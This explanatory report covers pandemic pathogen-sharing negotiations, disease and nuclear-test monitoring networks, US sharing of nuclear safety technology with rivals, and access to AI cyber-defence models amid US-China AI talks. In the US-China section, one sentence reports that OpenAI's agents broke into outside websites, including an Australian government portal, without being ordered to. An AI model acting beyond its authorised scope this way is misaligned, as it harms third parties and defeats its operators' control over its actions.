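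The refusal was dangerous because, without samples, the WHO laboratories couldn't tell whether the virus was adapting to spread between people or becoming resistant to drugs. Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer if either had happened. But Indonesia's complaint was fair, and withholding samples was almost the only pressure it could apply. Other developing countries supported the demand for a share of the benefits, and governments spent four years negotiating a new arrangement.

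Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in May 2011, countries agree to promptly share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that wants the samples signs a contract with WHO and chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least a tenth of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line or reserving a tenth for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use WHO's flu surveillance network also pay toward its costs, about $28 million a year in total. Signing the contracts before a pandemic avoids the bargaining that left COVAX behind richer buyers in 2020.

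No influenza pandemic has begun since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let companies export the promised doses. India's export ban in 2021 is a reason to doubt that they would. The framework also covers only influenza and was designed around physical samples. A company can now design a vaccine from a genetic sequence downloaded from a public database, without asking a laboratory for the virus.

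### The unfinished annex

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend the idea to other pathogens. They left the details of exchanging samples for benefits to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) explains that participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, and WHO would distribute them according to risk and need. Manufacturers would donate at least half of that share. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is complete.

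The annex was still incomplete in November 2026. Negotiators missed their May deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs from July. Both would use a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ on who holds the samples and data, what terms others must accept to get them, and when a company starts to owe something in return.

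Under the African Group's "federated" model, states or regions would keep control of the material. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with the country or a regional hub, and a separate benefit-sharing agreement with WHO, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. This would protect poorer countries from repeating Indonesia's experience, because nobody could use their data without a contract. However, negotiating these agreements could delay access. If an outbreak doubles every three days, it grows fivefold during a one-week delay. The European Union proposed a hybrid model instead.

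Ready-made contracts would reduce the conflict between speed and fairness, because a company that had already signed could start at once. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted drafts of such contracts. Negotiators still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, which WHO would then develop with each manufacturer. Leaving terms open would bring back the bargaining, and manufacturers have the stronger position once a pandemic has begun.

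Several definitions are also undecided. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators discussed in the September round which laboratories and databases would belong to the system, which pathogens it would cover, and whether to exclude influenza. After the November round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. In Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026), WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, cites that year's hantavirus outbreak and the continuing Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as reasons to finish.

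The United States, which gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, has emphasised its own monitoring. CDC's acting director praised the airport programme for working without "unaccountable global bureaucracies". The programme gathers useful data without anyone's permission, but it can sample only people who fly to America.

### The test-ban network

Governments have already built a worldwide monitoring network that shares its results with all members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, its members planned 337 facilities in 89 countries, and about nine in ten now work. The plan includes 170 seismic stations that record shaking in the ground, 11 stations that listen in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles,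 and 16 laboratories that analyse the samples.

Host countries own and run the stations that monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, usually through a local scientific institute. The treaty organisation in Vienna pays most of the cost from members' contributions, so a poor country can host a station without funding it alone. The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts combine them into lists of events. Every signatory can have the raw data and the lists, whether or not it hosts a station. The organisation leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, which makes it harder for any of them to accuse it of taking sides.

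The network works even though the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect have not done so. When North Korea tested a weapon of less than a kiloton in 2006, more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, although the network was only about 60% complete. Two weeks later, a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the explosion.

Civilian uses keep the stations valuable in years when nobody tests a weapon. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed about 230,000 people, members agreed to send data directly to tsunami warning centres, because the stations report large undersea earthquakes quickly. In 2011 the air samplers tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima nuclear accident around the world. A disease network can likewise stay useful between major outbreaks by tracking flu and measles, which Adalja and colleagues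 recommend as its everyday work.

Countries find it harder to monitor pathogens together than nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, so stations in neighbouring countries can detect a test even if the country that carried it out hosts none. A virus crosses borders only with people, animals or goods, and airport sampling can replace only part of the coverage lost when a country hosts no stations. Hosts are also more tempted to switch off a sewage station, because it is most likely to reveal an embarrassing outbreak in their own cities, while a seismic station mostly records events elsewhere. Even the test-ban network has this problem. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped sending data, and Russia said that sending it was voluntary.

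### Which data to restrict

The test-ban network gives raw data to its member governments but generally not to the public. Grimm would instead publish American sequencing data, as the US National Weather Service publishes its measurements, and CASPER already publishes its data. Open data lets outside scientists find what the operators missed. For a naturally occurring virus, fast publication is usually best. After Chinese scientists published the SARS-CoV-2 genome in January 2020, laboratories elsewhere designed tests and vaccine candidates within days.

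Sharing some data can still harm people. Untargeted sequencing also reads human DNA, which laboratories can remove from the data before publishing. Adalja and colleagues warn that results may reveal HIV or drug use in a community and expose its residents to stigma. This risk is small when results cover a region of a million people, but may be large when they cover a single housing block.

An attacker would learn most from the network's weak points, such as which cities it doesn't sample and how common a virus must become before an alarm. SecureBio plans to pay outsiders to look for ways past its system. It has good reason to keep the details of a gap private until it has fixed the gap, and then to publish that it did.

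An engineered pathogen is the hardest case because publishing its full genome would help vaccine makers but also help others recreate it. A PCR test needs only a stretch of about 100 nucleotides, so laboratories could share a test worldwide while only vaccine developers and DNA screening services received the whole sequence. Withholding the genome from everyone else would slow independent research, and someone would have to decide within hours whether the pathogen was natural. A sensible rule would make publication the default and allow a short delay only when there is specific evidence of engineering.

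### False alarms

A network that tests many samples will raise false alarms even if each test is very reliable. If 1,000 sites each test one sample a week and one test in 1,000 wrongly signals a new pathogen, the network will raise one false alarm a week on average. If a real pandemic threat appears once a decade, officials would see about 520 false alarms for each real one and would soon stop reacting.

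If an alarm also requires finding the same sequence in a second sample, and that test has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of error, false alarms fall to about one every 19 years. The errors are independent only if they have different causes, so a different laboratory should test the second sample. The extra test may take three days, during which a fast outbreak doubles. BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for biological attacks, has struggled with false positives and doubts about its value for money.

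Some accurate detections do not indicate a threat. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The sequence differed from the circulating strains and from the vaccine used in the United States, but exactly matched a vaccine used abroad. The most likely source was a traveller who had recently received that vaccine. A PCR test that identified the virus only as mumps could have sent health workers looking for an outbreak.

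A positive result is also weak evidence of where a virus came from. Vaidya, Pandey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* against using one to blame a particular flight or country, because passengers may have changed planes and airport sewage also comes from staff and restaurants. They add that a negative result doesn't prove that nobody on board was infected, since an infected passenger may not have used the toilet. A hasty announcement could lead to travel bans on a country with no outbreak, which would give other governments another reason not to cooperate.

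### Who has to act

Different public bodies have authority over different parts of the response. A local health department can trace contacts and offer vaccines, a national agency can order tests in hospitals, and only a government can close a border. WHO can declare an international emergency but can't make anyone respond. It declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments took few measures until March.

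Adalja and colleagues found that some American programmes have no link to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and in some cases the nearest city doesn't routinely receive results from its airport. Federal agencies don't always share data with each other, and some states share everything with the federal government while others share little. The programmes also collect and report data in different ways, so a signal from 10,000 people may look the same as one from a million. Adalja and colleagues blame governance rather than technology for the lack of sharing, and they recommend common reporting standards and targets for the time from sample to result and from result to action.

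Agreeing on the response in advance would save time. If a sequence were flagged once, the laboratory might have to test another sample within a day. If it were confirmed, the national agency might have to test hospital patients in the city where it was found and send a PCR test to other sites. The 24-hour period for notifying WHO would begin when the first infected patient was identified. The early steps are modest enough to take for a false alarm, and only the more disruptive ones, such as closing schools, would wait for confirmed patients. The plan would also need staff, whom American programmes already struggle to keep because their funding is short-term.

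## Sharing protective technology across borders and with rivals

Countries can warn each other about an outbreak at little expense. Handing over protective equipment, or the knowledge to build it, costs more and can backfire if the recipient is a rival. Even so, the United States has several times helped governments it distrusted keep their nuclear weapons safe.

### The case for keeping a rival safe, and the case against

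A government usually helps a rival out of self-interest. During the Cold War, a missile that a Soviet officer fired without orders would probably have landed on an American or European city. Thieves who stole a warhead from a badly guarded depot could have sold it to anyone. Guarding the depot costs far less than searching every ship that enters an American port.

Helping another country secure its nuclear weapons can also do harm. An engineer who explains how to protect a warhead may reveal how his own country's warheads work, and a spy who understands a lock may find a way around it. Advice that makes a weapon safer can also make it more dependable in war. Less obviously, a government that no longer has to pay to guard old warheads can spend the savings on new ones.

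A rival that feels safer may also take more risks. Suppose American advice cuts by 60% the yearly chance that any one warhead causes an accident or gets stolen. If the rival then feels able to keep 2.5 times as many warheads on alert, the total risk is unchanged (2.5 × 0.4 = 1), and the United States faces a larger alert force.

Recipients have their own reasons to refuse. Foreigners who improve the fences around a depot learn where it is and how its guards work.

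### Telling the Soviet Union about locks

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, while their own forces were still slowly installing them. In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar.

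He gave away little, because the useful part was the idea that a code could stop a soldier from using a weapon in his possession. Soviet engineers could design their own mechanism. Sharing a blueprint would have been riskier because it shows where the lock sits in the firing circuit, and anyone who stole an American warhead in Europe could have used it to try to bypass the lock.

The Soviet Union did fit locks of its own, but it is unclear how much American encouragement contributed, since Soviet leaders also feared losing control of their officers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the case that a record of contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

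### Securing the Soviet arsenal after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the main danger shifted from a Soviet attack to a loss of control over Soviet weapons. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, some 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons were spread over what became 15 countries. In 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar wrote a law under which the United States paid to secure and destroy these weapons.

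The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for more than 600 shipments of warheads from poorly secured depots to safer ones or to dismantlement sites. It improved security at 24 storage sites and replaced paper inventories with electronic ones. It also found civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their knowledge. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited.

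DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) compares the results with the starting stocks and the goals.

| | Starting stock | Done by May 2013 | Goal for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |

The programme cost more than $10 billion over about 25 years, or roughly $400 million a year, not counting related programmes in other departments. For 2013 the Obama administration requested about $880 million for all such work in the former Soviet Union, including $519.1 million for the Defense Department's part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. If a stolen warhead exploding in a large city would do $5 trillion of damage, the programme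 had to lower the yearly chance of such an explosion by 1 in 12,500 to pay for itself.

Nobody can measure whether American aid for securing Russia's weapons prevented thefts. The published totals count destroyed missiles, many of which arms treaties already obliged Russia to destroy. Critics in Congress also objected that American money let Russia spend more of its own on new weapons. The case for the aid is strongest for securing depots and shipments, which no treaty required and which Russia could barely afford at the time.

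Trust broke down before the work was finished. In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement in its existing form. By then it could pay for the work itself, and its officials worried about exposing secrets. A narrower agreement followed in 2013, but at the end of 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia stopped most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security. DTRA's later summary gives 7,616 warheads, the same number as in May 2013, so the programme stopped about 18% short of its goal.

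### Why some safety technologies crossed the border

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States shared some nuclear safety technologies and withheld others. He compared US cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including failed attempts. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the study found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

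Even governments that are close to war can share a simple safety measure by explaining the idea, as happened with the lock in 1962. Explaining the idea isn't enough for a complex measure, because much of what makes it work is practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working side by side. That work exposes sensitive details on both sides, so neither will begin it without a good deal of trust.

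In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories had closer ties with Russian laboratories than with Chinese ones. American and Russian laboratories built up regular contacts after 1991, and their scientists later worked together on warhead safety. Contacts with Chinese laboratories were newer, and Washington reportedly decided against sharing warhead lock technology with China because it might reveal too much about American warheads. The exchanges with China ended amid accusations in 1999 that it had stolen American weapon designs.

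US help in securing Pakistan's nuclear weapons followed the same pattern, although Pakistan was more a partner than a rival. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani warhead. According to press reports in 2007, it had secretly spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training for the guards. Pakistan accepted the equipment but kept Americans away from the sites, so the United States could not easily check how Pakistan used the money.

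American officials debated offering Pakistan the locks themselves, but lawyers doubted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it, since the treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a secret way to disable their weapons, and Pakistan developed its own codes.

| Recipient | What it got | What it did not get |
|---|---|---|
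| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | A design |
| Russia, after 1991 | Money, secure storage, joint work on warhead safety | Most further help after 2014 |
| China, 1990s | Laboratory exchanges until the late 1990s | Lock technology |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Guards' equipment and training | American locks |

With so few cases, Ding's explanation is hard to distinguish from others. Russia in the 1990s was poor, friendly and visibly losing control of dangerous material, so the United States had a stronger motive to help it than to help China. Trust also depends partly on such motives, since governments work harder to build it where they see an urgent need. The argument about complexity is better supported, because the Soviet Union received the idea of the lock when trust was very low.

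### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Missile defence can help a country win a war, so it gives a rival more to fear than locks and fences do. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down nuclear missiles. He met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the first afternoon records that Reagan proposed a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence while both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He said the shield would protect everyone if a "madman" got hold of such a weapon, and gave the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, as an example.

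Reagan himself described the Soviet objection that the United States might strike first and use the shield to stop the retaliation. An imperfect shield helps an attacker much more than a victim. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, each warhead that arrives destroys an average of 0.9 enemy warheads, and a shield stops 90% of those fired at it. Without shields, a country that strikes first leaves its enemy 100 warheads, all of which can get through in retaliation. If only the attacker has a shield, ten get through. The same shield would do little against a full surprise attack, because 100 of the 1,000 warheads would still arrive.

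The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this kind of problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it means no harm. Those states arm in response, and everyone ends up worse off. Jervis thought the dilemma was mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fortress, for example, cannot move into a neighbour's territory. But the Soviet Union could not tell whether a shield over a country with thousands of missiles was meant for protection or was part of a plan to attack.

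Sharing would have removed most of the advantage in this example. If both sides have the shield, only 100 of the first striker's warheads arrive, and they destroy 90 of the victim's. The victim has 910 left, and 91 of them get through in return, almost as many as with no shields. The offer therefore made sense if Gorbachev could believe it, but he did not. He told Reagan that the United States wouldn't sell the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment or "even milk factories", so sharing its most advanced technology would amount to a second American Revolution. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits, and Gorbachev replied that he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

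Besides the fear of a first strike, there was a political obstacle. Gorbachev said the shield did not worry him militarily, because the Soviet Union would find a different and cheaper response. He said his problem was persuading his people and allies to accept large cuts in missiles while the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, fell apart. He wanted both sides to commit to the treaty for ten years and to keep research on the shield inside the laboratory.

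The last American proposal accepted the ten years but allowed "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty", according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*. The two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted, and Reagan's administration had argued since 1985 that it allowed some tests in space. The talks ended over this disagreement, though the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that the leaders had nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years.

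Several things would have made the offer more credible. The United States could have begun by selling the Soviet Union less sensitive technology, which would have answered the complaint about milk factories. It could have promised to hand over working equipment before switching on its own, so that there would be no period when it alone was protected. Eliminating ballistic missiles first, as Reagan suggested, would have made the shield much less useful for a first strike. Limits on testing were the easiest condition for Gorbachev to check.

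Even with all this, the United States would have had a strong reason to break its promise to share the shield. A rival with a copy can study how to get past it, as attackers do with a published virus detector. A treaty doesn't bind future presidents very tightly either, as the United States showed when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Gorbachev therefore had some reason to want more than Reagan's assurance.

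### Who outside the United States has the strongest cyber models

AI models that find software flaws pose the same difficulty more acutely, because a government can use them both to break into a rival's systems and to protect its own against retaliation. American companies have so far given such models to allies and friendly countries.

OpenAI works with NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. OpenAI has also given access to its models to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and the software's makers have published fixes for all four. Ukraine's digital ministry uses OpenAI's tools to protect civilian services from persistent attacks.

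NATO's cyber defense work reached 300 billion OpenAI tokens (words or parts of words) a month. That figure is a better measure of cost than of protection, because AI agents reread the same files many times. A NATO agency wants to learn what the usage costs and to compare competing products, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*.

OpenAI also supported this year's Crossed Swords, an exercise organised by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, in which participants built AI agents for cyber operations. The exercise traditionally trains teams to attack simulated networks, which is a normal way to learn defence, but Russian observers can't easily tell it from preparation for attack.

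In June 2026 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a list that the Financial Times obtained from a person familiar with the matter. The list names Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None of the fourteen is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and India is the only one that isn't rich.

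Anthropic chose partners for Project Glasswing by how much damage an attack on their code could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion works well for software suppliers whose products run everywhere but poorly for small countries. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million people, so elsewhere a tax system or payment network could serve every citizen and still fall short of that number.

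### What this means for poorer countries

Most governments and central banks did not get early access to Mythos, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarizes a Rest of World article. Governments without access still benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a product they use. But they depend on a few foreign companies for that protection, and nobody with a strong model is searching for flaws in the software their own ministries have written or commissioned.

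Suppose that partners in programmes such as Glasswing maintain the software that contains half of a poor country's serious security flaws, and that the country's organisations install 40% of the repairs in time. Then 20% of the flaws get fixed in time. Giving the country a model to find flaws in the rest of its software would raise this to 40%, if its programmers could write the repairs. Without the model, raising the installation rate to 90% would get 45% fixed in time. Doing both would work best, but a donor who can afford only one should probably first pay for staff to install updates. These numbers are invented, but poor countries often do have trouble installing updates, because many of their organisations run old or unlicensed software and have few specialists.

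Harm from weak defences can also spread across borders. In 2016 hackers broke into the central bank of Bangladesh and sent fraudulent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its money. They tried to take almost $1 billion and stole $81 million, and American prosecutors later blamed North Korea. Bangladeshi investigators said that the central bank had no firewall and used cheap second-hand network equipment. The New York bank's own defences did not stop the theft, because the orders came from a genuine customer's computers. Criminals may also turn to unprotected targets when others are protected, and a country with no access to the best models is likely to have many unprotected targets.

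*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns more broadly that schemes built around a "club" of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, and critics say the same of the nuclear regime. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons. Most countries outside Glasswing have no such promise from anyone.

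Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to be careful, since thieves could steal a poorly protected ministry's access. An allied team could search the ministry's programs and send it the repairs without the model leaving trusted hands. But the ministry would have to show its code to foreigners, something Pakistan declined to do with its depots. Some governments will prefer an open-weight Chinese model that runs on their own computers, even if it finds fewer flaws.

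### The United States and China in 2026

China is the rival with the most advanced AI, and it has begun to discuss AI's dangers with the United States. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges during trade consultations in September as "candid, in-depth and constructive". At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

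A US-China hotline would address one version of the security dilemma. OpenAI's agents have broken into outside websites, including an Australian government portal, without anyone ordering them to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have trouble telling an accident from an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who sees a hotline as a step in the right direction for such cases. It also quotes an investor who asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. The governments had not yet settled either question.

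Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would have been a real transfer of safety methods. Afterwards he instead reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Neither side has published a way to check compliance or reported handing over a testing method.

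Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. From Beijing's side, the US is trying to keep its advantage while offering to talk about safety, much as it was when it offered the shield.

RAND advises that the United States should probably avoid technical cooperation with China on AI safety and concentrate on risk management procedures and incident reporting, because technical help might also advance Chinese AI. An AI system that follows instructions more reliably is safer but also more useful to an army, so safety is harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons, where a fence can protect a warhead without making it more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical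 Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four research areas and takes a less restrictive view, finding that shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements may be suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons are much riskier to share, since the questions themselves can reveal secrets.

In Ding's terms, a reporting procedure is like the idea of the lock, because a government can describe it in a document without showing anyone its models. Joint work on the models would need the kind of trust that American and Russian laboratories had in the 1990s. Even the older nuclear contacts between the United States and China have weakened. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement there, according to NTI (2026). Experts from both sides still met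 at the centre in July 2026, as they have several times since 2018. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023, are a similar unofficial forum for AI.
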